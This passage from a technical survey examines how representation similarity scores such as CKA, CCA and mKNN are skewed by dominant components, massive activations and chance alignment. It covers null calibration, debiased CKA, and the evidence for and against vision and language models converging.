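| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy began at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. By the time the CKA distance passed the threshold, only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

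The weighted formula explains the result. CKA between a representation and a copy without its smallest components is the square root of the ratio of Σλ² for the remaining components to Σλ² for all components. In the worked example, deleting all ten small components leaves CKA at 0.9995 and Procrustes similarity at 0.95.

The threshold makes the test stricter than some uses require. An auditor comparing a model with its own edited copy can count differences smaller than those between two seeds, and any deletion lowers CKA by some amount. The probe also measures what a classifier can extract from the layer, which may differ from what BERT uses. But a researcher who reads a CKA of 0.99 as "nearly the same information" would be wrong about this layer.

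### CCA across random seeds

Weighting all components equally causes the opposite problem. Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of the same model and of a model trained from another seed, averaging over five pairs of models. By PWCCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any layer of its own network. Changing the seed therefore increased the measured distance more than even a large change in depth did.

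CKA did better than CCA, placing layer 7 of one network closer to layer 7 of the other than to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance gave this result only when the layers within a network were at least four or five apart. Ding and colleagues suggest that random initialization adds noise mainly to unimportant components, that these components pass easily from layer to layer within a network, and that CCA gives their correlations too much weight.

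These two tests rest on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues also built a benchmark. In each set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. They then used each measure to calculate the distance from the reference to every other representation, and compared those distances with the gaps in accuracy. A good measure should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracy gaps do. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations between distance and accuracy gap for BERT.

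| What varied | Behaviour tested | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer | Probe: film-review sentiment | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe: film-review sentiment | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
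| Both seeds | Accuracy on pairs with antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Both seeds | Accuracy on pairs with numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance came first in only one row and last in none, but its average was slightly higher than CKA's (0.580 versus 0.557). On the image classifiers, the two measures performed about equally, and neither tracked accuracy on corrupted photographs, with correlations of 0.04 and 0.06. This comparison could not include PWCCA because the layers had more dimensions than there were images.

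The 100 models in the row on misleading sentence pairs had the same original training and similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. PWCCA tracked those differences best, even though Ding and colleagues computed it only on ordinary sentences. Some of its response to random seeds therefore reflects real differences in behaviour, which complicates the earlier conclusion about CCA.

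How far CKA fell behind in that row also depended on the layer. At layer 7, its correlation was 0.66, slightly higher than those of the other two measures. At layer 12, it was 0.19, compared with 0.47 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for PWCCA. A likely reason is that fine-tuning leaves the last layer dominated by the few directions that separate the answers, though the experiment did not test this. Larger benchmarks have since compared more measures with more kinds of behaviour.

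### A few photographs

The inputs can also produce a dominant component. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the block of similar layers to small groups of images. Davari and colleagues later removed this block by retraining.

In the layers inside a block, the first principal component explained most of the variance. Nguyen and colleagues found that most images had small coordinates on that component, but some had coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same images had the large coordinates across these layers, so the layers had nearly the same first component. The weighted formula then gives a CKA near 1.

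The images that stood out in one training run had blue backgrounds, while those that stood out in another run of the same architecture had white ones. Plain blue pictures produced even larger activations in the first network than the photographs had, and plain white ones had little effect. The second network showed the reverse.

Nguyen and colleagues then recomputed the CKA maps for the same networks without the most dominant images. Leaving out the top 10% eliminated the block in all three training runs of a 164-layer classifier, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. The high similarity between those layers therefore depended on how they represent a minority of the images. The block also appeared, though less strongly, with RBF and cosine kernels, and leaving out the dominant images eliminated it there too.

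These results weaken one argument for CKA. Kornblith and colleagues had defended its extra weight on large components partly on the grounds that separately trained networks develop similar ones. But in networks with a block, the largest component differed greatly between training runs. A few images with coloured backgrounds could therefore produce both high CKA between layers of one network and low CKA between two networks.

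Block structure does reflect something the networks learned. Randomly changing the colours of the training images greatly reduced it, which fits the idea that the first principal component detects background colour. Penalising that component during training eliminated the block structure without harming accuracy on new images, so the networks apparently don't need the background detector.

### Massive activations in language models

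Transformer language models have both dominant inputs and dominant dimensions. *Massive activations* are extreme values in a few dimensions on a few tokens (the word-pieces a model reads), often the first in the text. *Outlier dimensions* have extreme values on most inputs.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tracked massive activations through the Llama and Qwen model families. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, alternating between attention and feed-forward. The fourth block adds extreme values to the residual stream, the following blocks pass them on almost unchanged, and the 62nd adds values of the opposite sign that cancel them. Sun and colleagues trace the extreme values to feed-forward blocks that square and amplify a token's component along one direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that massive activations appear abruptly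 in one layer and then keep a stable direction, which makes the representations less diverse.

The sizes vary a lot between models and measurement methods. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports values of around 3,000, confined to three dimensions in each of three models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a peak of 643 for Pythia-410M. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Sun and colleagues did find massive activations in Llama-3-8B, so Li and Subramani may have missed the extreme tokens because they recorded only chosen words inside sentences.

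A single extreme token can determine a CKA score. Suppose two models process the same 10,000 tokens and their activations are unrelated. In each model, the activations have length 1 and are spread evenly over 100 directions. CKA is about 0.01. Now make one token's activation 100 times as long in both models, whatever its direction in each. Its entry on the diagonal of each Gram matrix rises from 1 to 10,000, and CKA rises to about 0.97, even though the activations for the other 9,999 tokens are still unrelated.

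*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a version of this for single texts. When the first token's activation is much longer than the others, the layer must have one dominant singular value. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, the first token's activation grew at the same depth where the representations became compressed. Li and Subramani saw similar compression across inputs. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components explained 95% of the variance, while Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2 became compressed more gradually.

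Leaving out the first token avoids part of the problem, but averaging over all tokens of a prompt does not. If the first token has a value of 3,000 in one dimension and the other tokens have values near 0 there, the average is about 300 for a prompt of 10 tokens and about 30 for a prompt of 100. That dimension then mainly reflects prompt length. Two models with such a dimension could have a high CKA on prompts of mixed lengths because both representations encode prompt length.

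Another remedy is to scale every token's activation to the same length, roughly as the model's normalisation step does before each block. In the example with 10,000 tokens, this would return CKA to about 0.01. Scaling would not help with a dimension that is large on every token.

### Cosines that depend on a few coordinates

Cosine similarity between inputs is at least as vulnerable to large dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so we can calculate how much each dimension contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel did this in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) for random pairs of words in four language models, each with 768 dimensions. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine was 0.89, and three dimensions contributed 97% of it. In two late layers of XLNet, another early language model, a single dimension contributed about 99%.

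In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two words whose vectors share only that value of 180 would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Earlier researchers had concluded that language models place all word vectors in a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel attribute the cone to a few "rogue" dimensions.

Centring does not fully solve the problem, because rogue dimensions also vary a lot from word to word. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosines without the top three dimensions explained 23% of the variation in the original ones. In one late layer of BERT, they explained only 5% after a single dimension was removed, so which words counted as similar had changed almost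 completely. In word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, they still explained 99.8% after one dimension was removed.

Much of the variation in these dimensions came from full stops and from a token's position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the words were, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

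*Standardising* was the most effective correction. It subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that all dimensions have the same variance. Afterwards, cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in every layer of all four models except for early layers of BERT. The late layers, which had seemed to lose word meaning, now did at least as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Removing the top seven principal components generally helped, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

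### CKA without the largest channels

Some researchers now remove the largest dimensions, often called channels, before computing CKA. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) did so in *LastOPD*, which studies how to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the internal activations of a larger one, Qwen3-4B. Before this training, CKA between the models' middle layers was 0.99, yet the small model scored 24.5 on a mathematics test and the large one 82.9.

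That contrast alone doesn't discredit the CKA score, because two models can represent a problem alike and differ in how well they solve it. The activations are better evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the size of each channel's activations over all layers and tokens of 64 texts, and found a few very large channels in all five models.

| Model | Channels | Median channel | Largest channel | Ratio |
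|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2,048 | 160 | 7,567 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 36 | 2,079 | 57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 54 | 4,448 | 83 |
| JustRL-1.5B | 1,536 | 48 | 1,532 | 32 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1,536 | 46 | 1,818 | 40 |

Squaring the ratio of a channel's size to the median gives a rough estimate of the channel's weight. For Qwen3-4B, a ratio of 57 gives a weight of about 3,250, more than 2,560 channels of median size would contribute together. If the channel also varies in proportion to its size, CKA squares that weight again.

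Yang and colleagues removed the largest 1% of channels from each model (20 from the small one and 25 from the large one) and compared all pairs of layers again. With all channels included, the middle layers had looked almost interchangeable, and layer 6 of the 36-layer large model was the best match for each of the small model's layers 1 to 15. After the removal, the best matches were closer to the same relative depth, but no layer of the small model had its best match among layers 16 to 26 of the large model, and CKA between the two models' last layers was only 0.38.

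The training method used a fixed linear map to bring the small model's activations into the large model's space. At the first training step, removing the largest channels lowered the average cosine between mapped and target activations from 0.88 to 0.29. Most of the apparent alignment was therefore agreement on a handful of channels.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *How Perturbations Propagate*, which measures how typing errors, replaced words and shuffled tokens change GPT-2's activations. Before computing CKA, they ranked the dimensions by variance on the clean text and removed the top five from both the clean and the corrupted activations. Random character changes and typing errors still lowered CKA the most, and shuffling lowered it comparatively little.

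If dimensions are ranked on the clean text alone, a dimension that becomes extreme only on corrupted text stays in the comparison and can dominate it. Ranking on both sets of activations would remove that dimension, which may be the corruption's main effect.

### What the large dimensions do

Removing large dimensions is easy to justify if the model doesn't use them, and Timkey and van Schijndel found some evidence that it doesn't. They set one dimension at a time to 0 and measured the change in the model's predictions. In GPT-2 and XLNet, setting the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity to 0 had almost no effect on the predictions.

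The results differ for newer models. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layers of eight models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters. They had each model predict the next token for 50,000 passages of 100 words. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand dimensions.

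Setting all the outlier dimensions to 0 lowered accuracy from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B, from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B, and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama-8B. It lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points in OPT-13B and 0.4 in Gemma-9B. Setting the same number of random dimensions to 0 never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

In most of the models, the outlier dimensions pushed predictions towards common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions and set the other 5,084 to 0, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. When they removed only the outliers, it predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. Guessing a common word is a sensible fallback, since "the" or "a" was the right answer 7.5% of the time.

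The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Timkey and van Schijndel removed dimensions one at a time from small models, while Macocco and colleagues removed whole groups from much larger ones and chose them by a different rule. Macocco and colleagues also distinguish their outliers from massive activations, which they did not find in any of the last layers, so a finding about either kind doesn't justify removing the other.

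Massive activations seem to have a function too. According to Sun and colleagues, they act as hidden parameters of the model. Suppose a token has a value of 3,000 in one of 4,096 dimensions and values of about 1 elsewhere. After normalisation, the large value becomes 64 and the others about 0.02, so later layers receive almost the same vector regardless of the text. Attention heads can direct attention to this vector when no other token is relevant.

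Models can apparently do without massive activations if the training set-up changes. Sun and colleagues suppressed them by altering the normalisation, without hurting language modelling. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, adding a gate after the attention step reduced the peak in Pythia-410M from 643 to 157. But *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that in standard transformers, massive activations keep training stable by absorbing pressure from unusually large gradients. They may therefore still matter in models that have them, even if models built differently can do without them.

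Yang and colleagues left the largest channels out of the training target as well as the CKA maps. The small model's score on the mathematics test fell from 11.3 to 5.6 with their baseline method, and from 55.6 to 45.3 when the training also included the large model's word predictions. They had expected the small model to learn better from the remaining channels.

Removal methods have their own invariances. Standardising, for example, depends on the coordinates. It turns the diamond from the earlier sections into a square. But if we first rotate the diamond by 45 degrees, its two columns already have equal variance, so standardising leaves it a diamond. CKA between the original and the rotated copy is 1 before standardising and 0.86 after. Removing the largest channels depends on the coordinates in the same way. Either step is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but for separately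 trained models it gives up the invariance to rotation that led researchers to choose CKA.

Removing the top principal components keeps that invariance, but researchers have to choose how many to remove. In the worked example, removing one component from each representation lowers CKA from 0.999 to 0, because the representations had only that component in common. Both scores are needed to show where the representations agree, so a paper should report the score before and after removal and say which components or channels it removed.

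## Similarity that arises by chance

Two representations with nothing in common can get a high similarity score. Two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 1,024 rows and 8,192 columns, have a linear CKA of about 0.89. A raw score therefore means little until we know what unrelated representations would score.

CKA between the diamond and its stretched copy, (2,0), (-2,0), (0,2) and (0,-2), is 0.86. The four points of one can be paired with the four points of the other in 24 ways. Eight pairings give 0.86 and the other 16 give 0.43, so a random pairing scores as high as the true one a third of the time.

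### Chance levels

CKA is high for noise because every input resembles itself. Suppose X and Y contain independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, with n inputs and d dimensions each. In both Gram matrices, an input's dot product with itself is about d. Dot products between different inputs average 0 and are typically about √d in size. When CKA multiplies matching entries, the products off the diagonal cancel out, but the n products on the diagonal are all about d² and add up to nd². The squared norm of each Gram matrix is about nd² + n²d. CKA is therefore about

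```
nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)
```

For CCA, the columns of X and the columns of Y each span d of the n - 1 dimensions left after centring. A random direction in one span has on average d/(n - 1) of its squared length inside the other, so the chance level of mean squared CCA is d/(n - 1). For mKNN, each list of neighbours is a random choice of k of the other n - 1 inputs, whatever the width of the representation. The table gives the chance levels for 1,024 inputs.

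| Score | Chance level | d = 512 | d = 1,024 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | d/(n+d) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Mean squared CCA | d/(n-1) if d is below n | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | k/(n-1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Mean squared CCA falls again in very wide layers only because its formula divides by the width, while at most n - 1 correlations can be above 0, where n is the number of inputs. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, mean CCA rose and fell in the same way, and PWCCA stayed near its maximum once the width passed n. SVCCA changed little with width because it first reduces each representation to a few components. RSA stayed near 0, as expected for a correlation between two unrelated lists.

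Real activations are not evenly spread noise, so their width alone doesn't determine the chance level. Statisticians solved the general case for the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, give the exact average over all possible re-pairings of the inputs:

```
average CKA = √(PR of X · PR of Y) / (n - 1)
```

PR is again the participation ratio, which is 1.47 for the diamond and 2 for the stretched copy. The formula therefore gives 0.57, which is also the average of the 24 pairings. For noise with as many rows and columns as the Llama matrix (450 prompts by 4,096 dimensions), chance CKA would be 0.90. For two layers of that size with a participation ratio of 30 each, it would be 0.07.

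In practice, wider networks tend to have higher chance levels. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths within two families, using the same 1,024 images. The score that shuffled pairs could reach rose with the combined width of the two models, with a correlation of 0.88.

Width also inflates CKA between related representations. Suppose X and Y share enough signal that CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the same arithmetic as above gives about 0.50 at a width of 512 and 0.92 at a width of 8,192. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, CKA in this set-up approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

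This can produce a spurious finding. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* compared two image classifiers with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures. CKA rose from the early layers to the late ones, but it rose in much the same way when the researchers shuffled the brain responses among the pictures, so the rise alone is not evidence that late layers resemble the brain more. The shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and the unshuffled scores were only slightly higher for functional MRI.

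### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600. Deeper models therefore have more chances to get a high score by luck.

If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 16,384 would be about four standard deviations above it. Gröger and colleagues prove that for M layer pairs, the gap between the highest score and the average grows no faster than the square root of log M, even if the scores depend on one another. Neighbouring layers of a real network have similar activations, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than M.

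How much this matters depends on the size of a standard deviation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, calculate it for debiased CKA, a corrected version of the score. The standard deviation over random re-pairings of n inputs is √(2/(n(n-3))), which is 0.014 for 100 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,024. Four standard deviations would add about 0.06 to the score with 100 inputs and less than 0.006 with 1,024.

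With many inputs, then, chance adds little to that score. Plain CKA has a further problem, because its chance level differs from layer to layer. A deeper model is more likely to contain some layer that uses many dimensions, and searching for the highest score tends to pick that layer. Deeper models are also usually wider, which raises the chance level of all their layers.

### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity score. They call it null calibration, after the null hypothesis that the two representations are unrelated. For a single pair of layers, it has four steps.

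1. Compute the score s for the true pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, with K at least 200.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the true one, and find the threshold τ, below which about 95% of them lie. With K = 200, τ is the 191st lowest of the 201 scores.
4. If s is no higher than τ, the calibrated score is 0. Otherwise, rescale it so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

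```
calibrated score = (s - τ) / (1 - τ)
```

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.39 if τ is 0.34, and 0.11 if τ is 0.55. The procedure also gives a p-value, the share of the 201 scores that are at least as high as the true one. If the representations are unrelated, the true score is equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted list, so the calibrated score is above 0 at most 5% of the time.

The rescaling can recover the true similarity as well as remove false positives. In the earlier example with shared signal, the raw scores were 0.50 and 0.92 and the chance levels are 0.33 and 0.89. Using the chance level as τ, both calibrated scores come out at 0.25, the correct value. (The actual threshold is slightly higher than the chance level, so calibration errs a little on the low side.)

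When the highest score over many layer pairs is reported, the threshold should be calibrated for that maximum. If each of 16,384 pairs is tested separately at a 5% error rate, about 800 unrelated pairs could pass. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs once, apply that same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recompute the score for every layer pair and record the highest. They repeat this with new shuffles and set the threshold τ from the resulting maxima. Using one shuffle for all the layers preserves the layers' similarity to one another. Separate shuffles for each layer would make the scores more independent than they are, and the threshold would usually be too high.

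Shi and colleagues dispute how this threshold affects trends across models when chance levels differ between layers. The dispute matters for the claim that vision and language models converge.

Calibration takes little computation for most scores. Shuffling only reorders the rows and columns of a Gram matrix, so CKA requires computing the matrix only once. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 for mKNN. CCA and Procrustes distance take longer because they need a new matrix decomposition for each shuffle.

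### Tests on synthetic data

To check for false positives, Gröger and colleagues generated unrelated representations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. They drew the numbers from a bell curve and from distributions with more extreme values. Raw scores rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs for most measures, while calibrated scores stayed at 0. No more than the intended 5% of unrelated pairs passed the threshold.

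A correction that always returned 0 would also pass that test, so the experiments also included a shared signal of varying strength. The detection rate rose quickly as the signal grew. When noise completely masked the signal, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, but calibrated scores fell to nearly 0.

The test for depth used unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers, each layer eight times as wide as the number of inputs. The highest raw CKA grew with the number of layers, as did the highest score after calibrating each pair separately. Only calibrating the maximum kept the result stable. Unlike the layers of a real network, the simulated layers were independent of one another, so this experiment probably exaggerates how much a search inflates scores in practice.

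They also tried subtracting the average shuffled score, which worked about as well as using the threshold. Converting each score to standard deviations above that average was less reliable, because chance scores for a bounded measure such as CKA can have a lopsided distribution.

### Debiased CKA

CKA also has a correction that needs no shuffling. Since the diagonals of the Gram matrices cause the inflation, debiased CKA leaves them out. It sets the diagonals of the uncentred matrices K and L to zero and computes

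```
H(K,L) = [ ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (ΣKᵢⱼ)(ΣLᵢⱼ)/((n-1)(n-2)) - 2/(n-2) · Σkᵢlᵢ ] / (n(n-3))

debiased CKA = H(K,L) / √( H(K,K) · H(L,L) )
```

Here kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of the i-th rows. The first term compares the two tables, and the other two terms centre them without comparing any input with itself. Unlike plain CKA, the result can be negative. For the diamond and its stretched copy, debiased CKA is 1 for eight of the 24 pairings and -0.5 for the other 16, so the average is 0. Shi and colleagues show that the average over re-pairings is 0 for any two representations for which the formula is defined.

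In the brain study, debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for functional MRI and still zero for MEG, so the apparent match with MEG had been an artefact.

Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA on synthetic data with 1,024 inputs, so the choice between them matters little for a single pair of layers. Debiased CKA is faster and has no random element, but its formula works only for CKA and does not correct for searching over layers.

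Debiasing matters most when inputs are few. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared layers of 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions on 25,000 inputs. For noise with the same dimensions and number of inputs, even plain CKA would be only about 0.04 to 0.08. The paper used debiased CKA anyway, and shuffled pairs scored at most 0.00054.

Papers do not always make clear which version of CKA they used. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) lists several estimators of H, and the score computed from any of them is called CKA. The most common estimator has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while another has a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Two papers can therefore report different CKA values for the same activations.

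### Samples of neurons

Neuroscientists face an additional problem because they can record only some of a brain region's neurons. This makes similarity look too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA does not correct for it. If two full populations have participation ratio γ and we record Q neurons from each, debiased CKA is on average about

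```
true CKA / (1 + (γ - 1)/Q)
```

With γ = 300 and Q = 200, two perfectly matching populations would score only 0.40. The brain study had presented debiased CKA as a fix for sensitivity to the number of neurons, because it gives 0 for random matrices of any width. Chun and colleagues reply that it removes that sensitivity only when the true similarity is 0.

Their own estimator also leaves out every term that compares a neuron with itself. They tested it on recordings from monkeys' visual areas by splitting the electrodes in one area into two groups, which should on average match perfectly, for a score of 1. Plain and debiased CKA scored well below 1, by an amount that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimator scored close to 1 even with few electrodes.

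Kang and colleagues correct for missing neurons in another way, by estimating how much the principal components of the recorded neurons differ from those of the full population. Their method assumes that the variances of the components follow a power law. If they don't, the correction could be wrong.

Whether an AI model needs such a correction depends on if its measured neurons are a sample or the whole layer. Suppose two layers each have 200 neurons, and each neuron is a random weighted sum of the same 300 independent inputs. The true similarity is 1 if the neurons are samples from much larger populations, but 0.40 if they are the whole layer, because each layer has then lost a different part of the input. Researchers can usually record all of a model's neurons, so debiased CKA is normally the better choice for comparing models.

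Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or squared Procrustes distance when both inputs and neurons are samples. One does exist for the distance they study, which is the squared difference between the two centred Gram matrices, without CKA's normalisation. The estimate's accuracy depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons but not on how complex the inputs are, and the most efficient design uses about as many inputs as neurons. Without the normalisation, however, the distance is not invariant to isotropic scaling. Xiong and colleagues also point out that setting a zero point by resampling does not correct a biased selection of inputs or neurons.

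### Inputs that are not interchangeable

Shuffling gives a fair comparison only if the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that when the representations are unrelated, every pairing is as likely as the true one. Inputs that come in groups can break this condition.

Suppose a test set contains ten passages from each of 100 documents. Two models might agree only in placing passages from the same document close together. A full shuffle destroys those groups, so the true pairing will easily beat the threshold. To test whether the models agree on anything beyond this grouping, the researcher has to keep the groups intact when shuffling. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data. Shuffling passages only within each document tests for agreement beyond document identity. Shuffling whole documents, with their passages kept together, tests whether the models relate the documents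 to one another in similar ways. The same care is needed when the rows are successive tokens of a text.

Giving inputs different weights also breaks the condition, according to *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022), because inputs with small weights tend to be more spread out and so are not interchangeable with the rest. The paper replaces shuffles with an average over all rotations and derives the exact mean, spread and skewness of the chance scores. Debiased CKA doesn't use shuffling, but it has the same underlying problem because its formula treats the inputs as independent draws.

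### Invariances after calibration

Calibration changes the zero point of a score but not which differences the score ignores. The two representations in the earlier example share one large component and differ in ten small ones, and their CKA is 0.999. Each representation has a participation ratio of about 1.2, so with 1,000 inputs the chance level is only about 0.001. The calibrated score is therefore still about 0.999 and doesn't show that the ten small components are unrelated.

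Calibrated CKA also stays at 1 when two representations are identical except for a common shift. If two models share only a dimension that tracks prompt length, shuffling the prompts breaks the match, so calibration counts the match as real similarity. This is statistically correct, because the agreement isn't due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the models represent meaning alike.

Calibration doesn't help when a score's invariances have already removed all the information. For example, when we use CCA to compare full-rank layers that are wider than the number of inputs, every shuffled pairing gets the same score as the true pairing. The calibrated score is then 0, even when we compare a model with itself.

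## Whether vision and language models converge

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis says that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one has learned only from pictures and another only from text. Its main evidence is a neighbour-overlap score on 1,024 captioned pictures. Several papers from 2026 re-examined that evidence and disagree about what the models share. Much of the disagreement is about how closely two representations have to match to count as the same.

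### The argument for convergence

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) give three reasons why vision and language models should converge as they become more capable. First, a representation that works for many tasks has to satisfy more constraints than one that works for a single task, so there are fewer such representations. Second, larger models are better able to find the best representation, if a best one exists. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which should keep large models from learning needlessly different ones. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and captions correspond to the shadows, and models are supposed to recover the statistics of the world that produced them.

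Huh and colleagues work out one idealised case exactly. Imagine a world of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one caption, so that neither leaves anything out. A contrastive learner trains to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Its ideal solution gives two observations a and b the dot product

```
f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a,b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ) + c
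```

Here P(a,b) is the probability of finding a and b close together, P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each on its own, and c is a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is 1.39. Pictures of the two events occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a picture model and a text model have the same dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels in the squared distance between a and b, which is f(a) · f(a) + f(b) · f(b) - 2f(a) · f(b), so every distance is the same in both models.

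Real captions leave out some of what an image shows, and some sentences can't be pictured. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information two kinds of data share limits how similar their representations can become, but leave open whether that limit matters in practice.

### The 1,024 captioned pictures

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They ran the pictures through vision models and the captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, so corresponding rows of the two matrices represent a picture and its caption. They averaged the language models' activations over the words of each caption, cut off extreme values, and scaled every row to length one. Then they computed mKNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

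The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists overlapped with those of the vision models. The relation was roughly linear, and the highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10, compared with about 0.1 out of 10 by chance. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

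*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* first used CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. The paper describes CKA's definition of alignment as too strict for its purpose, since it may not matter exactly how similar a model finds two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. It also tests a hybrid score, CKNNA, which applies CKA only to pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The trend became clearer as the number of neighbours decreased.

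mKNN is a reasonable choice of measure, but it tests only part of the argument's conclusion. The idealised learners match on every distance, including the one between the orange and Bill Gates. A rising mKNN score shows only that the models' sets of ten nearest neighbours for each input overlap more on average.

### Calibration and the Aristotelian version

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. For each pair, they calibrated the highest score over all layers against the highest scores after shuffling. Then they checked how closely each measure tracked the language models' capability.

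| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The raw CKA correlation of 0.86 does not necessarily contradict the "very weak trend" in the original paper. A correlation reflects how consistently a score rises with capability, so it can be high even if the score rises only a tiny amount.

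Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent global convergence arose mostly because wider and deeper models score higher by chance. They instead propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods (which inputs are near each other) but not on distances. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, which implies it. Comparisons of language models with video models gave a similar result, though only the two largest video models showed a clear rise in mKNN.

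Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are much smaller than before but not zero, so the calibrated scores weaken the case for global convergence without ruling it out. The evidence that even local distances disagree is also indirect. It comes from RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which showed no alignment after calibration. But with a very narrow bandwidth, each input can end up close only to itself, as in the cube experiment by Davari and colleagues. The true and shuffled pairings would then score alike whether or not the models agreed on distances.

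### Fifteen million candidates

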